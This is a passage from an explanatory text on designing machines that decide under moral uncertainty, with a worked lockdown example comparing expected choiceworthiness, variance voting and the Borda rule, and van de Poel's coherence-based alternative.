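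Designers can also include rare, important decisions in the test set more often than they occur in use, and correct for this when calculating the average. Suppose life-or-death decisions make up 1 per cent of a hospital robot's work but half of its test set. If the average loss is 0.4 in those decisions and 0.02 in the rest, the uncorrected test average is 0.21, and the corrected average, which estimates the loss in use, is about 0.024. The designer should report all of these figures, because the corrected average alone would hide the large loss in life-or-death decisions.

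### When people dispute the full rule

Van de Poel rejects MEC for decisions about acceptable risk because moral theories may not be comparable and because he thinks its results are hard to justify to the public. His example is a government deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Option | Utilitarianism (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarianism (0.2) | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
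| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

MEC and variance voting both select the full lockdown. The Borda rule selects the partial lockdown because no theory ranks it last. When people disagree about which full rule to use, a designer can measure the simplified rule's loss under each candidate, as a percentage of the gap between that candidate's best and worst options.

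| Choice | Loss under MEC | Loss under variance voting | Loss under the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Partial lockdown | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Full lockdown | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A shortcut that led to no lockdown would be the worst possible under all three rules, so the designer could reject it without settling the dispute. The other two options are harder to compare. A full lockdown has the smaller maximum loss, but choosing it for that reason adds another rule, one that favours caution. It would be more honest to report that the shortcut's quality depends on the disputed standard and let whoever is responsible for the machine decide.

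As an alternative, van de Poel suggests that decision-makers look for coherence among their principles, their judgments about particular cases and their moral uncertainty, adjusting each in light of the others. This method has no formula, so a designer who agrees with him can't calculate how much a simplified rule loses. She can still check that splitting a theory or changing its units doesn't change the machine's choice, and that the machine never chooses an option that every theory ranks below the same other option. She can then ask reviewers whether the reasons the machine gives would justify its decisions to the people affected.
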